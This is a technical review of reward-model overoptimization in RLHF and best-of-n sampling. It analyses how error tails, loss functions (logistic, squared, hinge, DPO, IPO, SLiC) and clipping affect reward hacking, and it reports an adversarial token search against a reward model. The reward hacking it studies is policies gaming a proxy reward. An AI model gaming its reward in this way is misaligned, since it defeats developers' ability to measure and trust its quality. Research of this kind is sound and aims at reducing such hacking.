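*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for best-of-n. If the true reward is bounded and the errors are normal, with a spread that depends on the true reward and is largest at a single value of it, then the true reward of the selected answer approaches that value as n grows. In simulations where the worst answers had the widest errors, the true reward fell by as much as 1.94 on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73, and best-of-n did worse than picking an answer at random. One of the failing reward models still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

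Dependence between error and quality also helps reconcile the theory with the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. If reward models have light-tailed errors, as the evidence suggests, independent errors would not have made the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to dependence, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' explanation that the proxy becomes inaccurate outside its training data.

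### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that were modest even by 2024 standards, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores on random text and the Starling scores on generated text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous because one plot contained an outlier and the Hill estimator, which estimates ξ from the largest values, stayed near 0.20 over part of its range.

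Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so the team also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm developed for attacks on language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for ordinary output, and its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in expected reward at a divergence of 13.4 nats. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence with about 1.7 million samples. The search therefore found no way to get extreme reward at low divergence, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed score also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed, because large errors could in principle offset large true rewards.

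Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) made much larger measurements in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six reward models, all among the leaders on RewardBench 2, to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. For one group of mathematics problems, they fitted nine distributions to the scores and tested the fit separately for correct and incorrect answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, a normal distribution passed the test for incorrect answers on 45% of problems, Student's t on 48% and a skewed normal on 67%. Allowing asymmetry thus improved the fit much more than allowing heavier tails. These tests depend mostly on the bulk of the scores, so they are weak evidence about the most extreme ones.

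Many of these distributions were left-skewed, meaning that the longer tail was on the low side, and optimization steers away from low scores. Five of the six reward models gave clearly left-skewed scores to both correct and incorrect answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K's grade-school math problems.

### From the loss function to the tail of the reward

The population minimizers derived earlier connect the loss function to the tail. Fix one opponent and give it a score of 0. Let u be the probability that an answer drawn from the reference policy loses to this opponent. With unlimited data, the logistic loss gives the answer a reward of r = log((1 − u)/u). The tail of r depends on how common nearly unbeatable answers are. Suppose the chance that u falls below a small value v is about C·v^k, for some constants C and k. Then

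P(r > t) = P(u < 1/(1 + exp(t))) ≈ C · exp(−k·t).

The reward has an exponential tail, which is light by definition. The tail would be heavy only if the frequency of nearly unbeatable answers fell more slowly than any power of v.

A light tail is not enough for the KL penalty to work, however. The optimal policy divides by Z, the expected value of exp(r/beta) under the reference policy. Its tail contributes roughly

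C·k · ∫ exp(t/beta) · exp(−k·t) dt,

which is finite only if 1/beta is smaller than k. Once 1/beta reaches k, Z is infinite, the objective has no upper limit and no optimal policy exists. At beta = 0.1, k would have to exceed 10. Each halving of the probability of losing would then have to make answers more than 1,000 times as rare. If u is spread evenly near zero, k is 1 and the penalty already fails at beta = 1.

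The calculation also narrows the scope of Kwa and colleagues' result about independent light-tailed errors. They take beta to zero, which requires exp(U/beta) to have a finite mean for every beta. Exponential tails are light under their definition but do not meet this requirement.

Other losses give different tails for the same preferences.

| Loss | Reward of an answer that loses with probability u | Tail of the reward | KL-penalized optimum exists if |
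|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | log((1 − u)/u) | C·exp(−k·t) | 1/beta < k |
| Exponential | ½·log((1 − u)/u) | C·exp(−2k·t) | 1/beta < 2k |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | 1 − 2u | nothing above 1 | always |
| Hinge | 1 if u < ½, −1 if u > ½ | nothing above 1 | always |

With the squared loss, exp(r/beta) can't exceed exp(1/beta), so Z is always finite.

The derivation describes the tail of the reward, and whether that tail is error depends on the true reward. If the true reward is the log-odds of winning, a very high score is correct. If the true reward is bounded, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, any score beyond the bound is error, and the error has the same exponential tail.

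Several idealizations separate this result from a trained reward model:

- All comparisons involve one opponent. With many opponents, the log-odds form a consistent set of scores only under the Bradley–Terry model.
- Training reaches the minimum for every answer. A single pass over the data leaves margins much smaller, while a few unanimous labels would push them toward infinity whatever the true value of u.
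- The power law continues down to u = 0. With finitely many answers it has to stop somewhere, and random labeling errors stop it early. If u can't fall below 1%, the logistic reward can't exceed 4.6.
- The optimizer reaches the exact solution, including answers it would almost never sample.

A cap on the reward makes Z finite, but the optimized policy still concentrates near the cap. With k = 1, beta = 0.1 and a tail that stops at 4.6, 99% of the policy's output has a reward within about half a point of the cap. Where Z is infinite in the idealized case, the policy in practice depends almost entirely on the highest scores. The measured distributions that are roughly normal or left-skewed have lighter upper tails than the derivation predicts, perhaps because the network's smooth dependence on its inputs and its short training affect the scores more than the population minimizer does.

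### The best number of samples

For best-of-n the table above hardly matters, since every row except the hinge's puts the answers in the same order. What matters is how the true reward varies with the rank of the score. Let Q(q) be the average true reward of answers at quantile q of the proxy score, where q = 0.99 is the point that 99% of answers score below. The expected true reward of best-of-n is

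∫₀¹ Q(q) · n · q^(n−1) dq.

The weight n·q^(n−1) concentrates near q = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, 47% of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines the hacking threshold as the value of n beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Setting the derivative of the integral to zero gives the equation for it:

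∫₀¹ Q(q) · (1 + n·log q) · q^(n−1) dq = 0.

Suppose the true reward equals q except in the top 1% of scores, where it is 0. The expected true reward is then n/(n + 1) · 0.99^(n+1), which peaks at 0.81 for n = 9 or 10 and drops to 0.36 at n = 100. In general, if the top fraction δ of answers has a true reward of 0, the best n is about 1/√δ, far below the 1/δ samples at which those answers start to dominate.

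The paper's further claim that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for quantiles from 0.9 to 0.999 and above 0.999999, and 0 elsewhere. The success rate then rises from 10% at n = 1 to 95% at n = 50, falls to 1% at n = 5,000 and rises to nearly 100% at n = 10 million. Gui and colleagues prove a correct version, in which the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than Q, so a single peak in Q gives at most a single peak in the curve.

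In a controlled test, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* used 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and made the proxy disagree with the true reward only among the highest scores. With disagreement in the top 5%, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from n = 50 onward. A second test used small proxies, trained with the logistic loss on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where hacking occurred, the softer rule reached the peak true reward without the later decline. Some proxies were so poor that it was best not to optimize at all. Finding the right setting requires true rewards for a sample of answers.

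### Error tails and the limit of best-of-n

Gui and colleagues work out where best-of-n ends up for a bounded true reward and independent errors. There are three cases:

- With normal errors, the true reward approaches its maximum.
- With exponential error tails, such as those of a Laplace distribution, it levels off between the average and the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average of the reference policy.

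The middle case applies to the exponential tail exp(−k·t) derived above, provided the error is independent of the true reward. If half of all answers are correct, with a true reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the others, the success rate levels off at 73% for k = 1 and 95% for k = 3.

The team ran simulations with n up to 512 samples and six levels of correlation between proxy and true reward. With Student's t errors of 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, true reward declined at every level of correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom it rose throughout, even though that distribution is also heavy-tailed, because true reward returns to its average so slowly that the decline lies far beyond 512 samples. In practice, whether a tail is formally heavy matters less than how heavy it is over the range the optimizer can reach. Measurements on a limited pool of answers also can't rule out a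 decline at larger n.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 answers per prompt, each known to be correct or incorrect. They compared the success rate among the top-scoring eighth of answers with the overall rate. The top eighth did worse in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. Eurus-RM-7B's success rate peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Starling-7B's fell 16.5 points and Nemotron-340B's 7.6, both declining from the start. Starling-7B is apparently the model that Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed, so its success rate fell even though its scores were light-tailed.

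Reward errors among the highest-scoring answers can also depend on the input format. On 500 mathematics problems with 256 answers each, accuracy did not decline significantly when the Tulu-3 8B reward model was given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual chat format removed most of the decline, so the missing chat format may have caused it.

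The shape of the score distribution poorly predicted which tasks and models would benefit from a limit on n. The spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The success rate among the top scores had an AUC of 0.983, but ordinary ranking accuracy did nearly as well at 0.972. Limiting n raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average and by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations.

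### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

Yano and colleagues treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If scores are normal, the maximum of n scores grows like μ + σ·√(2 log n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The mean matters most when n is small, and the standard deviation matters most when n is large. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the larger spread, best-of-n first improves and eventually fails. The two maxima meet at about

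n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones.

Both tails are light here, so the failure comes from errors whose spread depends on whether the answer is correct, as in the simulations with uneven errors. The next table applies the formula to the means and variances that Yano and colleagues report for GSM8K.

| Reward model | μ_c − μ_w | σ_c | σ_w | n* |
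|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen AI RM-RB2, 8B | 1.28 | 0.61 | 1.14 | 18 |
| RAMO, 8B | 1.2 | 0.70 | 1.18 | 22 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | 3.2 | 1.38 | 2.51 | 55 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 3.9 | 1.48 | 2.74 | 125 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 1.7B | 3.1 | 1.38 | 2.30 | 280 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 5.3 | 4.69 | 5.29 | about 10^17 |

These values are rough because the formula depends exponentially on small differences in spread and ignores how common correct answers are. Most of these scores are also skewed to the left, so their upper tails are shorter than a normal distribution implies.

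In 71% of all cases, correct answers had a higher mean reward and incorrect answers had a larger spread, which is the condition for eventual failure. Overall accuracy still rose up to n = 8,192. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version of Skywork, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. On the subset of problems where hacking occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. A rising average can therefore hide severe overoptimization on some prompts, although some decline is expected in this subset because it was selected for showing one.

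The team's remedy is to estimate n* for each prompt by fitting two normal distributions to the scores, and to stop sampling when n passes the estimate. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. For the same Skywork model, it raised final accuracy on the hacked subset to 8.6%, left overall accuracy almost unchanged at 39.4%, and used 28% fewer samples.

### Adapting to the tail of each prompt

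Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, also adjust the selection to each prompt, but they use "heavy tail" in a different sense. They scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and model the chance that a reward is within g of the maximum as g^(1/κ). They call the tail heavy when κ is large, which means that many answers score close to the maximum. Such a distribution is bounded, so it is light-tailed by the standard definition.

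The model has the same form as the power law in the derivation above, with k = 1/κ. If the scaled reward were an answer's probability of beating a fixed opponent, a large κ would mean that the tail of the log-odds shrinks slowly, which is the case where the KL penalty fails at moderate beta. Both uses of "heavy" therefore describe a similar danger, but κ depends on the reward scale. Converting the same scores to log-odds would change the estimate of κ without changing which answer best-of-n selects.

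The method estimates κ from the top scores for each prompt. When κ is small, it weights answers exponentially by reward, as a KL penalty would. When κ is large, it moves toward weights that grow only linearly with reward. Hsu and colleagues tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples per prompt. The true reward typically declined at large n under best-of-n and levelled off early under purely linear weights. The adaptive method reached higher true rewards than the linear one and avoided the decline. Its estimates of κ also varied widely across 500 general-instruction prompts, so a single estimate of a reward model's tail may be accurate for few of them.

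### The missing comparison of losses

No known study trains otherwise identical reward models with different losses and measures the tails of their scores. The models in these experiments differ in data, size, base model and training method, so their different tails can't be attributed to the loss. The closest evidence is indirect. The margin term in *Llama 2* pushed scores toward the extremes, and Hong and colleagues found that the tail of the distances between hidden states lengthened under the logistic loss.

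Comparing the two losses directly would require two measurements. The upper tail of the scores for each prompt would show whether the logistic loss produces the exponential tail that its population minimizer implies, and whether the squared loss shortens it. The true reward at each score rank would show whether the loss changes which answers score highest. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards, because average rewards miss discrepancies among the highest scores, but it does so for reward models from successive rounds of training and does not compare losses.

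## Experiments that compare losses directly

Most experiments that vary the loss measure something easier to measure than the tail of the scores. Some count how often the trained reward model ranks pairs correctly, and others use it to optimize a policy and judge the policy's answers.

### Ranking accuracy on RewardBench

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B on the same 80,000 pairs with eight losses. The table gives each reward model's percentage accuracy on RewardBench. The average weights the four categories equally.

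| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Logistic with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty for near-ties | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
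| Squared | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy on single answers | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss is best overall, but it leads the next two losses by only 0.1 and 0.2 points. That lead comes entirely from the Chat category, which has 358 pairs, so a 1.5-point difference is about five pairs. On the other three categories combined, the temperature variant and both focal variants score slightly higher than the logistic loss.

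The temperature variant divides the margin by a constant T, which is the same as training the ordinary logistic loss on scores divided by T. Both versions favor the same ranking and differ only in how training reaches it. Their scores on Chat still differ by 1.5 points, so a gap of that size isn't evidence about the shape of a loss. The paper reports one score per loss, and the sampling error of each average is about half a point. It also gives a single set of training settings for the 27-billion-parameter model and doesn't describe tuning them for each loss.

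The differences on Chat Hard are larger and fit the theory better. The four losses built on the logistic curve score between 91.4 and 91.8. The hinge and squared losses, which stop widening a margin once it reaches a target, score 90.2 and 89.0. The tempered loss scores 87.4 but has the best result on the easier Chat pairs, as one would expect from a bounded loss that barely responds to badly misranked pairs. However, its 4-point gap to the logistic loss on Chat Hard is only 18 of 456 pairs.

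Cross-entropy on single answers is the only loss in the table that does not depend on the margin. It pushes every preferred answer's score up and every rejected answer's score down, regardless of the answer it was paired with. Sun and colleagues present the same approach as an effective alternative to Bradley–Terry training. The loss's poor result on Chat may be because it pushes down the scores of good answers that lost to better ones, just as it does for bad answers.

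The choice of data mattered more than the choice among the margin losses. With the logistic loss, the same model scored 88.1 when trained on a different collection of 700,000 pairs. About 5,000 training prompts also overlapped with RewardBench. Retraining without them, and with early stopping, raised the score from 93.8 to 94.3, a change as large as the gap between the logistic and hinge losses.

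### Ratings against comparisons

A reward model can also be trained with a squared loss on ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on the same prompts and answers. Annotators first rated each answer from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness, then said which of the two answers to a prompt was better and by how much. After removing pairs with strong disagreement or no overall preference, the team had 6,766 comparisons for training.

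The comparison included a new "scaled" loss, m·log(1 + exp(−z)), where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference. This has the same effect as repeating a pair m times. The margin term used in *Llama 2* instead subtracts m from z inside the logarithm, so a pair needs a larger score difference to reach the same loss. At z = 3 and m = 3, the magnitude of the slope is 0.50 with the margin term, 0.14 with the scaled loss and 0.05 with the plain logistic loss. The scaled loss therefore uses the strength of a preference but stretches the largest score differences less than the margin term does.

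The team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss, choosing a learning rate separately for each one. In a second set of runs, they started from the model already trained on helpfulness ratings. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy.

| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistic with margin term | 91.5 | 93.0 |
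| Scaled logistic | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Squared, on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |

The margin term left the average score unchanged, but it raised safety by 4.1 points and lowered reasoning by 3.1. The scaled loss raised the average by 1.2 points. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) cited these results when it adopted the scaled loss for its conventional reward models. Every pairwise loss did better when the model was first trained on ratings, though this also gave those models a second set of labels.

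*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison across a pool of smaller language models and found that training on ratings beat Bradley–Terry training by a large margin. The gap was much smaller for stronger models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The pairwise data leave out pairs of answers that annotators could not tell apart, so the Bradley–Terry models also had fewer answers to learn from.

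The best loss can change with the amount of data. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier RewardBench results for a 2-billion-parameter reward model. With 400,000 training pairs, label smoothing raised the average score from 68.2 to 70.6. With 40,000 pairs, it lowered the average from 64.2 to 61.1, mainly because the safety score fell 12 points.

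### Why these scores say little about the highest rewards

Two losses could produce reward models with equal benchmark accuracy but very different resistance to optimization. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that makes the reward model score it above everything else. A benchmark the size of RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs, would contain about six such answers. They would raise the share of wrongly ranked pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is within the noise of every comparison above. Best-of-n with n = 1,000, however, would select such an answer 63% of the time.

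The benchmark also doesn't measure the size of the margin, which matters for a KL-penalized policy. Chat Hard comes closest to testing the top of the range, because it mostly compares good answers with very good ones. But even its answers are fixed in advance, whereas an optimizer searches for answers that the reward model overrates.

### Six losses with the same trade-off

Tang and colleagues tested the six losses they had compared in theory by training policies directly, as in DPO. Their setup resembled Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabeled a summarization dataset and later judged the results. The policies were much smaller, though the paper gives their size as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another. For each loss, the team tried a range of beta values and two learning rates, saved the policy every 2,000 steps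 up to 20,000, and measured its win rate against a strong fixed opponent.

Every loss led to overoptimization, with the win rate rising and then falling as the KL divergence from the starting policy grew. When Tang and colleagues pooled all checkpoints for each loss, the six curves looked alike, with similar peaks at similar divergences. The exponential loss had a slightly higher peak, which they say may not be significant. With 256 prompts per evaluation, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment could not have detected small differences.

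The best beta differed between losses. The squared and truncated quadratic losses performed best near beta = 1, and most of the others near 10. At large beta, these two losses kept the policy closest to its starting point, followed by the hinge loss, while the logistic, exponential and Savage losses let it move the most. At small beta there was little difference. The Taylor expansion predicts that the logistic loss needs only twice the beta of the squared loss. The values of beta mentioned in the results are all powers of ten, so the experiment can't show whether the true factor is closer to two or to ten.

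A second experiment used the original human labels and had the language model PaLM 2 judge 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best with beta between 0.1 and 1, and they performed about equally well at beta = 0.1. That setting hardly tests the tails of the losses. A margin of 5 at beta = 0.1 requires ρ = 50, so training must change the relative odds of two answers by a factor of about 5 × 10^21. Even a margin of 1, where the hinge and squared losses reach their minimum, requires a factor of 22,000. Many pairs may never have reached the region where the losses differ most.

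### Overoptimization under DPO, IPO and SLiC

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers fewer losses but larger models. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's on 256 prompts.

Win rates rose and then fell under all three losses. When beta was small, they typically peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The decline in these runs began before training had used any pair twice, so repeated exposure to the same labels can't explain it. Further runs with DPO and SLiC showed the same pattern for a Gemma model trained on dialogue.

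DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO kept the KL divergence lower at the same beta and was less prone to overoptimization, with little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. Model size mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. Under all three losses, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point, and its performance began to decline almost immediately.

IPO's advantage is compatible with the similar curves that Tang and colleagues found. A squared loss regularizes more strongly at a given beta, so a policy trained with it may stop before reaching the divergence at which quality falls. IPO would then be safer at a fixed beta but no safer at a given distance from the reference policy.

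SLiC is harder to fit into the division between losses that keep widening the margin and losses that stop. Its hinge loss is flat beyond a margin of 1, yet SLiC behaved like DPO. Tang and colleagues also found that the hinge loss restrained the policy less than the squared loss did. One possible reason is that the squared loss pulls a margin back when it overshoots. The hinge loss has no gradient there, so it would not counter any updates on other pairs that keep raising the margin through shared parameters.

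The team also checked whether ranking accuracy predicts policy quality. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had almost no relationship with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relationship disappeared within each model size. Training loss did not predict policy quality any better than accuracy did.

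### From implicit rewards to separate reward models

Both experiments used implicit rewards, so their results may not apply to separate reward models. One reason is that the theorem that makes the two approaches equivalent assumes training reaches the minimum of the loss, but the best policies in these experiments came from checkpoints saved long before that.

Another difference is that DPO-style training includes beta in the loss, so changing beta moves every pair to a different part of the loss curve. With a separate reward model, the developer chooses beta after the loss has shaped the scores. Changing beta can then correct scores that are uniformly stretched, but it cannot undo the squared loss's compression of large differences. Best-of-n has no beta, so the finding that losses perform alike after tuning does not directly apply to it.

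A third difference concerns answers that nobody compared. Suppose there are three possible answers, and annotators have compared only the first two, preferring each of them once. Any convex loss is lowest when the margin between those two is zero. With a uniform reference policy, a policy that gives them half the probability each meets this condition, but so does one that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%. No choice of convex loss rules out the second policy. When the same team trained a small recurrent network on a toy decision tree with a single preference, all three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences absent from the data.

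A separate reward model would also give the third answer an arbitrary score, but the policy would move toward that answer only if the score were high and the optimizer sampled it. In DPO-style training, any probability that the compared answers lose must go to other answers immediately. These methods may therefore have a cause of overoptimization that separate reward models lack, and it would affect every loss about equally. Similar curves across losses for implicit rewards are weak evidence that the loss does not affect a separate reward model.

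### Ties among good videos

The clearest case of two reward models with similar accuracy but different results under optimization comes from video generation. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked single videos as pass or fail for physical plausibility and deformed subjects. Pairing a passing video with a failing one gives an ordinary comparison. Training on these pairs alone doesn't limit how much scores can differ among passing videos, so the reward model can give some of them very high scores because of a superficial feature.

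The team therefore added pairs of two passing videos, labeled as ties. The loss for a tie is

½·log(1 + exp(−z)) + ½·log(1 + exp(z)),

which is lowest when both scores are equal. At a score difference of 3, the slope of this loss has size 0.45, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary pair at the same margin. One tie thus pulls two passing videos together nearly ten times as hard as one ordinary pair pushes a passing and a failing video apart.

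The team trained reward models on 350,000 ordinary pairs, with or without 150,000 ties, and used these models to fine-tune the video generator HunyuanVideo with reinforcement learning. Human fidelity is a benchmark score for the anatomy, clothing and consistent identity of people in the videos. Motion quality is the score from a separate reward model.

| Training of the reward model | Accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
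|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning of the generator | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Ordinary pairs | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Ordinary pairs and ties between passing videos | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Ordinary pairs and both kinds of tie | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Ties between passing videos, plus cross-entropy | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

Including ties between passing videos raised accuracy by less than a point but doubled the gain in human fidelity. The advantage also appeared with a different design for the reward model's output, where human fidelity rose from 0.867 to 0.886. Most of the gain in the main experiment came from one component, the consistency of a person's identity, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860.

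The benefit disappeared when Lian and colleagues also added ties between failing videos, with a loss that models ties as a separate outcome. They attribute this to wrong labels, since one failing video may be much worse than another. The result also suggests that the improvement did not come from extra training pairs alone.

The team explains the benefit by the way the optimizer standardizes scores. The optimizer generates eight videos per prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four videos fail and score 0, and four equally good videos pass. If three of the passing videos score 3 and the fourth scores 6 because of a superficial feature, their standardized scores are 0.54, 0.54, 0.54 and 1.98, so training reinforces the overrated video almost four times as strongly as each of the others. If all four passing videos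 score 3, each has a standardized score of 1.00.

Ties help most when a group contains both passing and failing videos. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any uniform compression of a group's scores, so if all eight videos pass, shrinking the differences between them has no effect, and an overrated video keeps its full advantage.

The last row of the table comes from a test of whether less contrast is always better. Adding a cross-entropy loss on the pass and fail labels reduced the average margin between passing and failing videos from 3.72 to 2.97. Accuracy barely changed, but the fine-tuned generator did worse. Because the optimizer standardizes the scores, the smaller margin, which the team blames, can't be the cause by itself. The relative spacing of the scores must have changed too.

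The evidence for less reward hacking is indirect. It consists of better final scores on outside measures, reported without any spread across random seeds, rather than a curve that shows the proxy reward rising while quality falls. Lian and colleagues also recommend ties only for kinds of quality where two passing videos are practically equal. If a pass means only that a video is good enough, labeling two passes as a tie teaches the reward model to ignore differences among the best samples, which *Chasing the Tail* identified as the most important ones to get right.

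### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Zhang and colleagues combined the logistic and squared losses in one reward model, which has two linear output layers on a shared network. The first layer uses the logistic loss to learn a single score from comparisons. The second uses the squared loss to predict ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. In one version, the developer discards the second layer after training, so the result has the same form as an ordinary reward model.

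The team optimized a 2-billion-parameter policy against these reward models with PPO and best-of-n, and scored the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. When the prompts resembled the training data, the gold score under the ordinary logistic reward model rose slowly during PPO and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under best-of-n with the smaller reward model, the gold score fell as n grew. With joint training, the gold score rose throughout in both cases, even when the second output was discarded.

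Training two separate reward models and combining their scores worked less well than joint training. On prompts unlike the training data, gold scores rose during PPO with the combined models, but the combination did worse than the ordinary logistic model in best-of-n. The benefit of joint training therefore seems to come from what the shared network learns rather than from averaging two scores.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the first output improves. Under the theorem, the average predicted rating of any answer is at least c·r − ε, where r is the score from the first output and c and ε are constants, so a high score would guarantee good ratings. But the theorem assumes bounded features, which makes both outputs bounded, and any two bounded outputs satisfy an inequality of this form if ε is large enough. Unless ε is small, the theorem doesn't explain the improvement.

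Joint training also uses more information. In the tests on unfamiliar prompts, the team kept only rated answers that already appeared in the comparison data, so the ratings added new labels but no new text. Separating the effect of the squared loss from that of the ratings would require turning the same ratings into extra comparisons and training on them with the logistic loss alone.

### Reconciling the results

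The experiments that found little difference changed only the function applied to each margin, not the training pairs. *SoliReward* and joint training also added information about good answers to the training data. A tie indicates that neither of two good videos deserves a higher score, and a rating places an answer on a scale with a maximum. Changing the function of the margin can't add this information, because an ordinary pair doesn't show how either answer compares with the rest. The finding that the shape of the loss matters little is therefore consistent with these methods reducing reward hacking.

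Two methods from earlier sections improved results under optimization without new labels, but they also use information other than the margin. The penalty studied by Hong and colleagues acts on the average score of a batch, and NormBT uses the distance between the network's internal representations of two answers. The sigmoid loss may be an exception, since it changes only the function of the margin, and models trained with it scored a few points higher than those trained with DPO in the language-model tests of Nishimori and colleagues.

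Tuning hides some of the differences between losses that a developer would encounter in practice. Tang and colleagues used a gold model to find and compare the best points of each curve. A developer without one has to choose beta and a stopping point by less reliable means. IPO then has an advantage because it constrains the policy more tightly, so setting beta too small does less damage.

Scale probably matters too. The gap between ratings and comparisons narrowed for stronger models, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts when they built the ordinary logistic reward model on a 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 2-billion-parameter one. Both results suggest a good base model makes up for some weaknesses of a loss. Hong and colleagues found the opposite trend for their penalty, which helped larger reward models more. The largest language-model policy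 in this section's optimization experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, so it is unclear which trend holds for the much larger models developers now train.

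## Bounding the reward after training instead of changing the loss

A developer can also keep the logistic loss and reshape the reward model's scores before optimizing a policy against them. The simplest way is clipping, which lowers every score above a ceiling to the ceiling. *ODIN* (2024) describes clipping as widely adopted and says it can reduce reward hacking by ignoring the excess reward a policy might gain from exploiting the reward model. In *ODIN*'s experiments, the KL penalty made little further difference once clipping was included. Later methods use smooth curves derived from preference probabilities.

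### Turning log-odds back into win probabilities

Each prompt is given a reference answer, and z is an answer's score minus the reference answer's score. The subtraction cancels the constant offset for each prompt, which comparisons cannot determine. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(z) is the probability that the answer beats the reference, so using it as the reward converts the log-odds that the logistic loss recovers back into a probability. Another option is log σ(z). The table compares these rewards at four values of z, with the slope in parentheses.

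| Reward | z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 3 | z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −3 (1) | 0 (1) | 3 (1) | 8 (1) |
| Clipped at −5 and 5 | −3 (1) | 0 (1) | 3 (1) | 5 (0) |
| Log-sigmoid | −3.05 (0.95) | −0.69 (0.50) | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.0003 (0.0003) |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.9997 (0.0003) |

The log-sigmoid reward is the negative of the logistic loss on a pair in which the answer beats the reference, and the sigmoid reward is one minus the sigmoid loss on the same pair. Both flatten out for answers far better than the reference. For answers far worse, the log-sigmoid keeps a slope near 1, while the sigmoid is almost flat, so the policy gains little reward from improving them slightly.

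Averaging σ(z) over many answers from the reference policy gives an answer's win rate against that policy. When pairs are drawn independently, the squared loss also scores answers by their win rate, but on a scale twice as wide. If the answers in the data come from the reference policy and the Bradley–Terry model holds, squared-loss scores with a given beta give the same optimal policy as the averaged sigmoid reward with half that beta.

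Converting rewards to win rates after training has an advantage when annotators compare some pairs much more often than others. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6, uneven comparisons led the squared loss to rank the best answer second, while the logistic loss recovered the true rewards. Converting those rewards into win rates against a uniform mix of the four answers gives 0.16, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.84, in the correct order.

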